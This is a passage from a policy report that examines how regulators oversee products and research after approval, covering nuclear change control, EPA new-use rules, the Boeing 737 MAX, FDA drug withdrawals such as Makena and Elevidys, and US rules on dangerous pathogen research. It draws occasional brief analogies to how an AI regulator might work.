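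Under two more criteria, a change needs approval if it could create a type of accident that the report does not cover, or a malfunction with a new kind of result. For example, two digital controllers might each be more reliable than the mechanical ones they replace, but if both run the same software, one bug could disable them together. An operator that looked only at the average failure rate would miss this risk.

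The last two criteria protect the safety analysis. The operator needs approval if a change would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material. It also needs approval to depart from the approved method of calculating safety, so that it cannot make a change look harmless by switching to a more favourable method.

For every change it makes without approval, the operator must write down why none of the criteria applied. It must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary at least every 24 months and keep the records of changes to the plant for as long as it holds the licence. This lets an inspector check the reasoning years later, even for changes the operator considered trivial.

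Small changes can still add up without fresh approval, because the safety report is updated to include each one and the next is compared with the updated version. Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed limits this problem for radiation doses. Roughly, an increase counts as minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the plant's current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. Successive increases of that size can never reach the limit, but seven of them would use up more than half of the original gap, since 0.9^7 is about 0.48. The guidance also sets a lower ceiling on the dose, which can stop the increases sooner.

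### When someone else finds a new use

The rules for drugs, devices and reactors bind the approval holder, but US chemicals law can also bind other companies that want to use the same substance differently. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can designate a use of a chemical as a "significant new use". Any company that wants to make or process the chemical for that use must then notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance and, since 2016, wait for the agency to finish its review.

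When deciding whether a use is significant, the EPA considers the chemical's expected production volume and how the use would change people's exposure to it. The same solvent can expose people to more of the chemical in a spray can than in a sealed machine. The EPA often issues a significant new use rule after it has let one company make a new chemical under certain restrictions. Without the rule, a competitor could make the same chemical without those restrictions.

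In January 2024, the EPA applied this approach to 329 PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) that companies had stopped making or using. Nobody could bring them back without an EPA review. The EPA had to act before anyone resumed making or using them, because a use already under way doesn't count as new. It also has to define a use before it can require notice of it, so the rule does little about uses that no official has imagined. An AI regulator would have the same problem. It could write a rule today requiring notice before anyone connects a model to laboratory robots, but it would have to keep adding other uses as customers thought of them.

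### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a detailed safety analysis can become outdated as the product changes. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. In the early design, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and it activated only when both the g-force and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air were high.

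Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the requirement for a high g-force before MCAS activated, so a single faulty angle sensor could now set it off.

*The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still contained the figure of 0.6 degrees and did not account for the fact that the software could activate again after a pilot had corrected it. The tail could move a little under 5 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected activations would take it to its limit.

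False readings from a sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general they had not known. *The New York Times* reported that the FAA's rules did not require a second look because the change did not affect how the aircraft flew in extreme situations.

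The FAA had a baseline, and some of its staff had noticed the change, but nothing required anyone to compare the new MCAS with that baseline. A test like the nuclear one would have required Boeing's engineers to write down whether the new version could malfunction with a different result from the old one. The answer looks obvious now, because the new version had four times the movement and a single sensor controlled it, but it may have been less obvious in 2016 to engineers who assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds and switch the system off.

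### How much to review

The NRC thinks its own rule, § 50.59, already makes it review too many changes, although the MAX might suggest that regulators should review far more. In 2026, it proposed to loosen the rule as part of a broader licensing reform. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, says this reform may be the agency's most consequential in a generation.

NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes to change the rule on methods of calculation. Computer models of reactors have improved greatly since the NRC wrote the current criteria in 1999, but an operator may need a licence amendment to replace an old method with a better one. The NRC argues that this discourages operators from adopting better tools and takes up its staff's time with changes that improve the safety analysis. It would instead approve an operator's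 process for checking models and let the operator change methods within that process. This resembles the FDA's plans for AI devices, and the NRC cites other FDA guidance on computer models as a precedent.

The proposal would also let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in accidents or malfunctions is minimal. One such estimate is core damage frequency, the predicted rate of accidents that damage the reactor's fuel. Operators would still have to maintain safety margins and back-up protections, and the other six criteria would remain.

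The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion before discounting. But that total includes many other reforms, from siting to the length of licences, so it is little help in estimating the cost of reviewing changes. The agency was also acting on a presidential order to overhaul its regulations in order to add generating capacity to the grid. Its argument about outdated methods is still persuasive, because a rule that makes safety improvements expensive will lead to fewer of them.

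A review is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose a review costs $1 million, including the cost of delay, and a dangerous change would do $1 billion of harm. If reviewers would always catch the danger, the review is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds one in 1,000. If they would catch it only half the time, the chance must exceed one in 500. The chance is far lower for a new pill colour, but for software that can push an airliner's nose down, even a small chance justifies a careful review.

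But the person who estimates that chance usually works for the company that wants to make the change. Clear criteria help limit the resulting bias. The NRC revised its test in 1999 because operators had applied the previous one inconsistently. Written reasons also help, provided someone outside the company reads them. Boeing's engineers might still have judged the new MCAS safe in a written evaluation, but an FAA engineer who read it would have learned that the limit was now 2.5 degrees.

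## Finding dangers in approved drugs and withdrawing them

Change control doesn't address harms that doctors discover after approval in a drug that hasn't changed. To deal with those, a regulator needs post-market surveillance (the search for harms among people who use a product after approval) and the power to act on the findings. The FDA has had some of both for decades. It often adds warnings to drugs already on sale but rarely removes one, and removal can take years if the maker resists.

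### Why trials miss rare harms

Trovafloxacin's trials had too few patients to reveal its liver damage, and many trials are even smaller. If a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9999^3000) of including even one case. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will have liver failure.

One case in a trial might not make anyone suspect the drug either, because people also get liver failure from viruses and from too much paracetamol. The company would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and many more to show that the drug was the cause. A trial of that size could take years, and patients who might have benefited would go without the drug in the meantime.

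### How the FDA hears about harms

Drug companies must tell the FDA about any side effect that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days of learning of it. But companies depend heavily on doctors and patients for this information, and they generally have no duty to report anything. Doctors and patients can also report directly to the FDA, but mostly they don't. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting, and the median study found that 94% of side effects had gone unreported.

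Individual reports work best for harms that are unusual and come on quickly. A doctor whose previously healthy 30-year-old patient develops liver failure a week after starting a new antibiotic will probably suspect the antibiotic. A drug that causes heart attacks is harder to catch. Suppose a million people in their sixties take it for a year, and 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack anyway. If the drug causes another 2,000, each doctor sees at most a few more heart attacks, in patients at an age when heart attacks are common. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so the FDA can't estimate from them alone how common a harm is.

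Searches of health records can help with both problems. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build a system, now called Sentinel, that draws on insurance claims and medical records from many millions of patients. Analysts can compare the rate of heart attacks among people on one drug with the rate among similar people on another. But someone usually has to suspect that a drug causes heart attacks before anyone looks for them, and the comparison can mislead if doctors give one of the drugs to their sickest patients. Records are also less useful for a rare-disease drug with only a few hundred users.

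### What the FDA can do about them

The U.S. Code gives the FDA and its parent department five main powers over a drug already on sale, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Power | When the government can use it | What it means for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Required study | New safety information has emerged, and existing reports and record searches can't answer the question | It must run the study to a timetable and report its progress |
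| Ordered label change | New information belongs on the label, and talks with the company have failed | It must submit the new wording or appeal |
| Restricted distribution | The drug's benefits outweigh its risks only with extra controls | It can sell the drug only under those controls |
| Withdrawal | The drug is unsafe, or the evidence no longer shows that it is safe or effective | It must stop selling, after notice and the chance of a hearing |
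| Suspension | The drug is an imminent hazard to public health | It must stop selling at once, with an expedited hearing afterwards |

The FDA has to choose the least burdensome kind of study that would answer its question. It can't require a clinical trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments, if an observational study would be enough. On paper, the penalty for breaking the study timetable without good cause is severe, since the company may not go on selling the drug.

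Label changes follow a strict timetable. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is necessary, and talks with the FDA can last another 30. The FDA then has 15 days to issue an order, and the company has 15 more to submit the label. That makes 90 days in all, unless the FDA extends the talks or the company appeals. The FDA can shorten the timetable to protect public health.

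Restricted distribution can keep a dangerous drug available to people who need it. Isotretinoin, for example, treats severe acne but can cause serious birth defects, so patients who could become pregnant need negative pregnancy tests before a pharmacy will dispense it.

Suspension is the fastest way to stop sales of an ordinary drug, but the law requires the secretary of health and human services to make the decision personally, without delegating it to the FDA. In 1977, Secretary Joseph Califano suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

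The FDA has had general powers to require studies, order label changes and restrict distribution since 2007. Before that, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, the FDA could only ask companies to agree in writing to further studies. *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019) reports that, unless required to, companies seldom retest a new drug for the use the FDA first approved.

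### How often a danger turns up later

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety announcements. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

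Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals. For nearly all the dangers it found, the FDA warned people and left the drug on sale. That may often be right, because a warning can keep a useful drug away from the patients it would harm. But the study counted the FDA's actions rather than injuries, so it doesn't show whether the warnings worked. It also counts a drug with an undiscovered danger as having no event.

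Safety events were about twice as common among drugs that the FDA approved close to its decision deadline. Reviewers may have been rushing, or the hardest drugs to judge may take the longest to review.

The powers granted in 2007 seem to have helped a little. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared new drugs approved before and after March 25, 2008, using 560 approvals from 2001 through 2019. The time to the first safety action did not differ statistically significantly between the two groups. Among drugs that had an action within five years, however, the median time fell from 3.1 years to 1.8.

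The second result covers only 91 drugs, and other things changed over the same period. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that the researchers thought the new deadlines for label changes could explain the faster action, but their study could not establish the cause. They also found that the first action came much later for rare-disease drugs, which is consistent with harms being harder to spot when few people take a drug. Only 1.4% of the 560 drugs left the market for safety reasons.

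### Drugs approved on early evidence

Some drugs reach patients before anyone has shown that they help. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* lets the FDA grant "accelerated approval" if a drug affects a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug might qualify by shrinking tumours before its maker knows whether patients live longer. The FDA can then require a confirmatory trial to test whether the drug has the predicted benefit.

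*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* tracks 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. The FDA had converted 33 to full approval, and 8 were still waiting. The other 11 had left the market, only two of them because of safety problems.

Confirmatory trials are often late. Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues examined accelerated approvals from 2012 to mid-2021 and found, according to HCPLive, that 54 of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 had missed their deadlines. The median trial finished 3.5 years after approval. *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* (Eglovitch, 2023) adds that companies faced few consequences. A company has little financial reason to hurry, since it can sell the drug during the trial and may have to stop if the trial fails. Recruiting patients can also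 be hard once they can get the drug without risking a placebo.

More recent figures look somewhat better. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in the FDA's database as of January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, and the worst was almost five years late. One of the drugs treats a type of lung cancer, and an estimated 34,000 to 37,000 Americans are eligible to take it.

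Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, describes research by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues on 88 trials that companies owed for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. The companies had completed 76 of them by the end of 2023. This is consistent with the other studies, because a trial that finishes three years late still counts as completed. Siebert and colleagues also looked beyond accelerated approvals. The FDA's own tally does too, and RAPS reports that it shows most post-approval studies on schedule. Companies had published 94% of the completed trials of effectiveness but only 75% of those on safety.

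Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA had long said that confirmatory trials should be underway before approval, but RAPS reports that an official told a conference the agency could not require this. The FDA now has that power. It must also set out the conditions for any required trial by the date of approval, and companies must report progress roughly every 180 days.

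The 2022 law also created a shorter route to withdrawal. The FDA can use it if the company delays the trial, if the trial fails, if other evidence undermines the case for the drug, or if the company promotes the drug with false claims. The company gets an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal instead of a full hearing. The FDA must still invite public comments, and it must consult outside advisers if the company asks and they have not already advised on the matter. The law sets no deadline for any of these steps, and AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* questions how fast the procedure really is.

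### Makena

Makena was a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a small study and required the company to run a larger one. In March 2019, the company announced that the larger trial, with about 1,700 women, had failed. About 11% of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, almost the same share as in the placebo group.

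The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena in 2020, and the company requested a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdrew the approval on April 6, 2023, along with the approvals of eight generic versions. That was four years after the trial failed and, as Craven (2023) notes in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, two and a half years after the agency proposed withdrawal. According to Fortune (2023), the FDA had never before formally forced a drug with accelerated approval off the market, because other companies had given in once the agency made its intentions clear.

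Makena's known side effects included blood clots and depression, and nobody had discovered a new danger. Patients had accepted those risks in exchange for a benefit that did not appear in the larger trial. Covis (2023), which owned the drug by then, stressed that it had been the only approved treatment for these women. That explains why doctors and patients wanted to keep it, but it doesn't show that the drug worked.

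The shorter procedure did not apply to Makena, because the 2022 law excluded withdrawals already in progress. The FDA first used it against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, and took about seven months from its proposal in July 2023 to its decision in February 2024. Even so, Richard Pazdur, who ran the agency's cancer centre, called the withdrawal "arduous". In comments summarised alongside Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*, he said that such fights take reviewers away from other drugs.

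### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. It uses a harmless virus to deliver a gene that lets the body make a shortened form of a protein that muscles need. The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2023, although some of its own scientists doubted that the treatment worked. A year later, it gave full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

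In June 2025, Sarepta Therapeutics stopped shipping its gene therapy Elevidys for patients who could no longer walk, after two teenage boys treated with it died of liver failure. A 51-year-old man died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. Sarepta told the FDA about his death on June 20 but left it out of a mid-July public announcement about a new warning and layoffs, according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025).

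On July 18, the FDA halted Sarepta's trials of the related therapies and asked the company to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, arguing that its data showed no new danger for patients who could walk and that the therapy in the third case had a different dose and manufacturing process. The FDA was more worried about the virus the products had in common.

The FDA ordered the trials to stop, which the law allows at any time if participants face an unreasonable risk, but for the approved product it began with a request. Gene therapies are licensed under a separate law, but WBUR reports that formal removal can take months or even years, so the FDA usually asks informally and companies almost always comply.

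Sarepta resisted the FDA's request for three days. Its shares had fallen by more than 35% on the day of the request, and it still needed the agency's agreement on a new safety label. On July 21, it said it would pause all US shipments from the close of business the next day. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reports that the company wanted to preserve a good working relationship with the agency. The fight over Makena suggests that regulators can't rely on this kind of pressure when a company is prepared to defend its drug.

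Sarepta's pause in shipping Elevidys was short. After investigators concluded that the therapy had not caused the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil, the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. Those shipments had resumed by July 30, while the hold for other patients remained, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). In November 2025, the FDA added a boxed warning and limited the approval to patients who can walk. Sarepta was still selling Elevidys in July 2026, though sales were declining, according to Fidler's *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (2026).

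### Why withdrawal is slow

Patients come to depend on an approved drug, and some will believe it is keeping them alive. They may be right, even if the drug doesn't help the average patient. When Sarepta paused shipments of Elevidys, its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Update on ELEVIDYS Shipments in the U.S* (2025) described the events as unsettling for families. Duchenne keeps progressing while officials investigate, so a boy who loses the ability to walk during a long pause could also lose his chance of treatment.

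Approval also shifts the burden of proof. A company has to show that its drug is safe and effective before selling it, but once approved, the drug stays on the market until the government makes a case for removing it. The U.S. Code allows withdrawal when new evidence means that a drug is no longer "shown to be safe", so the FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. It does have to gather the evidence, offer a hearing and write findings that could survive a challenge in a federal appeals court. Anyone designing an FDA for AI would have to decide who carries the burden of proof after a model's release.

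A hearing protects companies from hasty or politically motivated decisions and can correct the FDA's mistakes. But a company can usually keep selling its drug until the process ends, so one with a failing drug has a reason to use every step.

Withdrawal can also look like an admission that the FDA was wrong, especially if its own scientists had objected to the approval. The Institute of Medicine's point that a withdrawn drug doesn't prove a reviewer made a mistake applies even more strongly to accelerated approval. Some drugs approved on early evidence will fail, and if none did, the FDA would probably be rejecting too many good ones.

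Supporters of accelerated approval can reply that slow withdrawal is a tradeoff for getting drugs to patients sooner. If the FDA insisted on complete evidence first, it would delay good drugs along with bad ones. Citeline's *Confirmatory Studies For Rare Diseases Shouldn’t Need To Start Before Accelerated Approval* also reports concerns that the rule on starting confirmatory trials early could hinder work on rare diseases if it applied to every drug. The FDA has been cautious about defining the rule, and its January 2025 guidance on when a trial counts as underway was a non-binding draft.

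The reply is a good reason to wait for trial results, but a poor reason to delay withdrawing a drug after its trial has failed. Suppose the FDA grants early approval to ten drugs, each taken by 1,000 people a year, and seven turn out to work. If the confirmatory trials take three and a half years, patients get 24,500 patient-years of useful treatment that they would otherwise have missed, along with 10,500 of useless treatment. Many patients with a fatal disease would accept that. But each further year spent withdrawing the three failed drugs adds 3,000 patient-years of useless treatment, with its side effects, and doesn't bring the seven good drugs to anyone sooner.

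## Making researchers stop and report unexpected results

Withdrawing a drug is slow partly because patients already rely on it. Few people rely on a half-finished laboratory experiment, so a funder could in principle halt one within a day. But the funder first has to learn that something has gone wrong, and when an experiment produces a dangerous virus, the researchers may be the only people who know.

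Dual-use research could do good, but someone could also misuse it to cause harm. A study of how flu spreads between mammals might help vaccine makers prepare for a pandemic, but it might also help someone cause one. Reviewers can weigh this when they read the proposal, but sometimes the danger appears only in the result. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had tried to make a virus that would sterilise mice, a farm pest in Australia. They had instead made a mousepox virus that killed mice, including some vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox. A committee reading the original proposal would have seen a pest-control project. AI developers face a similar problem because they learn much of what a model can do only after training it.

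### From listed germs to listed effects

The first US rules relied on lists. In late 2011, scientists learned that two teams had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In March 2012, the government told its funding agencies to search their projects for 15 agents and toxins, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus, and for seven experimental effects, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. A project counted as "dual use research of concern" only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed effect.

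Under a 2014 policy, a scientist using a listed agent had to alert a university committee if the research produced, or could reasonably be expected to produce, one of the seven effects. The university had to notify the funder within 30 days after its review.

The list included no coronaviruses. In October 2014, the government separately paused new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review of research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". HHS reviewed projects before they were funded, and only if the funding agency referred them.

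A policy issued in May 2024 combined the two approaches and covered many more agents. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that make an organism more dangerous by giving it new or stronger traits. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The White House science office approved one on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

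The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents and applies to any biological agent. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes broadly resemble the effects in the 2012 policy. The government can still fund a project that only might lead to one of them, once an independent federal body has reviewed it and confirmed that the ban does not apply. The body should normally make its recommendation within 90 days.

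### What is in force in December 2026

The 2026 policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but much of the system it requires does not exist yet. Funding agencies had to publish guidance within 120 days, by November 17, although the policy's introduction allows 180 days. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still listed the guidance from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as awaited in late November. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees, and agencies have until then to add the new duties to grants and contracts.

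The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the federal review body are in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused. As of early December 2026, the ban is official policy, but the procedure for deciding which projects it covers is unfinished.

### Who must notice, and what happens next

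The policy requires the scientist leading a project to keep checking it against the definitions. The required next step depends on how serious the problem looks and whether the federal body has already reviewed the project.

| What the scientist finds | What happens to the work | Whom the scientist informs | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreviewed project might lead to a listed outcome | It should stop | The funder, after a first analysis of risks and benefits with the university's committee | None given |
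| The risk of a reviewed project has increased | It should stop | The committee, the university's designated contact and the funder | None given |
| Any project may now fall under the ban | It must stop immediately | The committee, the contact and the funder | 24 hours |

For a reviewed project, the duty to stop also applies if the "context" changes. This could include gradual changes outside the project, which most drug and device rules don't cover. For example, a virus might become more dangerous to work with because a vaccine against it stops working.

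It can be unclear when the 24-hour deadline starts running. The start is easier to identify for accidents, because a scientist who pricks a finger with a contaminated needle knows when it happened. Under the rules that NIH (2026) proposes to replace, laboratories must report some exposures immediately and other significant incidents within 30 days. A surprising result usually emerges more slowly. A scientist who sees a virus growing unusually fast may suspect a faulty measurement and want to repeat the experiment. But the policy requires work to stop as soon as it "may" meet the definition, so repeating the experiment first could be a violation. Deadlines for reporting AI incidents raise the same question about when the time starts.

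A scientist or university that fails to "recognize and report" unexpected dangerous research can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, so a university that knowingly gives a false assurance could owe three times the government's losses.

A scientist who reports an unexpected result may still lose the project. The ban covers research that "achieves" a listed outcome, even if nobody intended it, so an honest report can end the project's funding. An ambitious researcher with an ambiguous result therefore has a strong motive to dismiss it as normal.

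Outside checks do little to counter that motive. The federal body can audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their proposals raise no concern. These audits can catch someone who should have foreseen a danger, but they are much less likely to catch someone who made an honest proposal, saw an alarming result a year later and kept quiet.

### The select agent rules

The 2026 policy leaves in place the government's stricter controls on some germs and toxins, known as the select agent rules. Under these rules, which Congress strengthened after the anthrax letters of 2001, anyone who wants to possess a listed agent generally has to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. This duty applies regardless of who funds the work, because it comes from a statute rather than the terms of a grant.

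The registration provides a detailed baseline, covering particular agents, places, people and activities for up to three years. A laboratory that wants to add an agent or change what it does with one must first get its registration amended. Inspectors can arrive without warning, and the government can suspend or revoke the registration. Possessing a listed agent without registering can be a crime.

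A few kinds of experiment need separate approval in advance, including deliberately making a listed agent resistant to a drug if this could make the disease harder to control. The rule also forbids keeping the products of an unapproved experiment, so a laboratory can't do the work first and apply afterwards.

Prior approval works well when scientists know what they are about to make. The rule on drug resistance applies to deliberate attempts, so it would not have required approval for an experiment in which resistance appeared by surprise. Officials also have to update the select agent list as science advances. In 2021 they added certain hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19, but the ordinary COVID-19 virus is not on the list. A duty to report results could catch some of what the list misses, if people comply.

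### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

One condition of this kind became the subject of an audit, a congressional investigation and a five-year funding ban. EcoHealth Alliance was a New York non-profit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people. In May 2014, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, gave it a grant to study the risk of bat coronaviruses infecting humans. According to The Intercept (2023), the grant was worth about $3.7 million, of which nearly $600,000 went to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

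The HHS inspector general's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) describes how the condition came about. EcoHealth submitted its second annual report on May 13, 2016, and fifteen days later NIAID wrote that the work might fall under the 2014 funding pause. EcoHealth replied that its planned hybrid viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous. It also offered to stop at once and inform NIAID if any of them grew faster than specified limits.

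NIAID accepted the offer and decided that the pause did not apply. In 2018, it decided that the new review of pandemic pathogens did not apply either, but it added a condition to the terms for the grant's fifth year. EcoHealth had to notify NIAID immediately if an experiment produced a virus whose growth exceeded that of natural strains by more than one log (tenfold). Further work on such a virus might then need the department's review.

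This was a good condition by the standards of the field because it had a numerical trigger and used a natural virus as the baseline. The 2016 exchange had also shown that the agency could react quickly when a report arrived on time.

EcoHealth submitted its fifth-year report on August 3, 2021, though it was due at the end of September 2019. NIH's manual required staff to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but the auditors found no sign that anyone had done so for almost two years. Lauer (2021), the NIH deputy director responsible for outside research, requested the report in a letter of July 23, 2021, and also asked for EcoHealth's agreements with its partner laboratories and their audit reports.

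When NIH staff read the late report, they concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the tenfold limit and that EcoHealth should have told them immediately. EcoHealth argued that the result was a follow-up analysis of an experiment it had already described in its fourth-year report, so NIH had known about it since 2018. It also disputed that the virus had shown enhanced growth. The data measured viral genetic material rather than live virus, and EcoHealth argued that the difference between the strains had disappeared by the end of the experiment. EcoHealth also maintained that it had tried to file the late report in July 2019 and that NIH's website had locked it out.

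The auditors found that EcoHealth had started a report on the website in July 2019, but they found no evidence that it had finished uploading it. NIH could not determine whether the two annual reports described the same experiment, and the auditors did not judge the science themselves. They agreed with NIH that mentioning a result in an annual report is not immediate notification, but they also found that NIH had never clearly explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should give notice. Their recommendation that NIH define "immediate" was the only one of 15 still open in July 2026, according to HHS OIG.

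EcoHealth's argument about the earlier report has some merit. If the fourth-year report did contain the result, NIAID staff received it and raised no alarm. But the condition was meant to get experts to look at a surprising virus before anyone did more work on it, and a few lines in an annual report were a poor way to do that.

The case does not settle where COVID-19 came from. NIH told the auditors it did not believe either experiment was associated with the virus that caused the pandemic.

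The condition was harder to enforce because NIH had no direct relationship with the Wuhan institute, which ran the experiment, and relied on EcoHealth to supervise the work. EcoHealth staff met their Wuhan colleagues at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019. But after the pandemic began, the institute stopped cooperating, and EcoHealth could not obtain the scientific records that NIH wanted.

NIH also mishandled its first attempt at a remedy. In April 2020, more than a year before it received the missing report, it terminated the grant "for convenience", which was not a valid reason under federal rules, and failed to tell EcoHealth how to appeal. In July 2020, NIH reinstated the grant and immediately suspended it over concerns about safety in Wuhan. Between the termination and September, it awarded EcoHealth two new grants for other projects.

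HHS took much stronger action on May 15, 2024, when it suspended EcoHealth's federal funding and proposed to debar it, which would exclude it from federal money for a period. The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Suspends Funding and Proposes Formal Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance* (2024) attributes this to an investigation by a House subcommittee, which had accused EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, of repeatedly violating the terms of the grant. HHS began a separate action against Daszak days later.

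EcoHealth contested the case for eight months. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) lists a response in July 2024, a proposed settlement in September and another response on January 13, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025) reports that the department debarred both EcoHealth and Daszak for five years four days later. By then, more than five years had passed since the missed deadline.

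The public heard about this case because it went badly, so it doesn't show that such conditions usually fail. A scientist who stopped an experiment and telephoned the funder would not have made the news. The case does show that a numerical limit in a grant is not enough if the funder and the researchers can disagree about what to measure, when to measure it and what counts as reporting a result. The 2026 policy adds the clear deadline that EcoHealth's condition lacked, but it has no equivalent of the tenfold limit.

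### The Boston University experiment

In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid they had made from two variants of the COVID-19 virus. It was deadlier to laboratory mice than one of its parents and less deadly than the other. Newspapers compared it with the milder parent and reported that the university had created a more lethal virus, while the university compared it with the deadlier parent and replied that it had made a less dangerous one. A rule that requires researchers to stop and report when a virus becomes "more dangerous" therefore has to specify which virus it is being compared with.

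The university and NIAID also disagreed about whether the scientists should have told the agency about the experiment. Emily Erbelding, who headed NIAID's microbiology division, told the news site STAT that the team's grant applications had not mentioned the work and that its progress reports had not made it clear. She said the agency would have wanted to discuss it in advance. The university answered that it had no duty to disclose the experiment because it had paid for the work itself, and NIAID's money had only helped to develop tools that the scientists used. The university's biosafety committee and Boston's public health agency had both approved the research.

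A rule that works through grants depends on distinctions like the one the university drew. The same scientists could have to report one experiment to the government but not the next, depending on which account paid for it, even though the virus is equally dangerous either way.

The 2026 policy closes part of this gap. A university that receives federal life sciences funds must now evaluate all its life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and once a year report any that meets the definitions to its main federal funder. An annual report would reveal such an experiment, but possibly months after the scientists had finished it.

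A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures and is warned that not doing so may affect its chances of getting federal funding later. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, such as using software to design a dangerous virus, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. It applies once a scientist proposes to make the virus in a laboratory.

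### Harmless work that stops too

Many scientists fear that the new definitions will catch too much. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that some of them had called for tighter rules. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) quotes the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longstanding advocate of stricter oversight, who thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

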